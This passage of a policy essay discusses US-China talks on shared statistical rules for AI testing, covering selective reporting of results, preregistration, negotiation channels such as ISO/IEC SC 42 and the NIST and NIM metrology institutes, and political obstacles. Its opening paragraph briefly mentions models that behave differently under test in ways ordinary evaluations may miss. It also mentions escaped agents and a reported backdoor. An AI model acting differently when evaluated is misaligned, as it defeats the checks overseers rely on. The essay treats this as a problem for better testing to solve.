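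Formulas cannot make a test valid, as the objection says, but that is a reason to include validity in the talks once the two sides have agreed on the easier rules. Both countries have this problem, and at the Brookings event Sheehan named models that behave differently under test as a subject for technical exchange. The House report similarly finds that Chinese models can behave differently in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. The report is hostile to Chinese AI, but better tests would also help address its concerns.

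### Selective reports

A tester can calculate every error bar correctly and still mislead readers by choosing what to publish. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 50% of the time, and its government's testing institute runs ten tests of 100 questions each but publishes only the lowest score. That score would average about 42%, with a correctly calculated margin of error of about 10 points. A government could also publish nine reassuring tests and leave out the tenth.

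Preregistration would make selective reporting harder. Before testing, each institute could publish a digital fingerprint of its plan, which would reveal nothing about the contents. It would release the plan with the results, and anyone could check that the plan matched the fingerprint. Readers would notice if an institute had registered ten tests and reported only one, though it could still omit a test it had never registered without their noticing.

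Either country can check the other's report on an open-weight model by running its own test, but it cannot do this for a closed model. Shared statistics are therefore much more useful for comparing results on open-weight models than for reassuring a rival about closed ones.

### Whether easy talks would displace harder ones

Diplomats like agreements that require no concessions. Kimmel reports that China hawks think long negotiations suit Beijing because they delay changes it opposes, and adds that both governments may want talks for appearances' sake. A statement on the "science of AI measurement" would look good at a summit and could become an excuse to postpone discussing biological weapons or escaped agents. Working on it would also leave the few people in either government who understand AI testing with less time for those subjects.

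Some harder subjects depend on measurement. For example, the two governments could not apply a common danger level until they had agreed how to decide whether a model had reached it. But they need no statistics to discuss which dangers matter most, and they should start that discussion before the statistical work is finished.

The best protection is to keep the work small and separate from the main agenda. A few specialists could write the common rules and run one worked example in several months, while senior officials discussed weapons and incidents. This work would be only a minor part of a program such as "AI safety in parallel", and Sheehan accepts that even the wider program may be insufficient.

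### Channels and obstacles

The most visible channel is the official AI dialogue, where Bessent expects the two sides to discuss testing. Unofficial dialogues are more numerous, and Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of twelve between China and the West. Chan argues that official approval still matters because Chinese participants need a signal from the top leadership that Beijing wants the discussion.

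The two countries also meet in SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Either delegation could propose a document there on reporting uncertainty in AI tests. Other countries would help draft it, so neither country would control the text. The US export rules on standards work would probably allow American experts to discuss it with Chinese companies. International standards usually take years, but formulas for the standard error will not go out of date in that time.

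The two countries could also compare AI evaluation results through their metrology institutes, NIST in the United States and NIM in China. CAISI is part of NIST, and NIM belongs to the State Administration for Market Regulation, which issued China's two AI testing standards. Staff at both institutes already know how to compare results with a foreign counterpart, but neither institute has announced plans to do this for AI.

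Mismatched delegations have caused trouble before. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts to the Geneva talks in 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Asia Society's analysts thought the American side had too little institutional support. Both accounts suggest that each delegation needs technical experts as well as people with authority. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where companies and universities have much of the knowledge and governments make the decisions.

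**Hostility in Congress** would make it risky for American officials to take part. In the November report, the two House chairmen compare Chinese AI models to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. They accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models. Among other steps, they recommend penalizing this copying and working with allies. A CAISI official who proposed a meeting with Chinese testers would probably have to explain it to the chairmen's committees.

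The White House is cautious too. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump showed little enthusiasm for further guardrails because he wanted the United States to stay ahead. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Xi called for cooperation on safety while Trump rejected global AI regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The administration should find a voluntary note on error bars easier to accept because it would not regulate anything.

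Distrust has also grown in China. Xiao writes that after a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Xiao also criticizes Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the dialogue, which has left the United States to shape much of it.

In September, Xiao had advised both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers. Bessent later defended the restrictions, saying American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. Chinese institutes would probably need Beijing's permission to join a technical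 exchange, and each new restriction gives officials there another reason to refuse.
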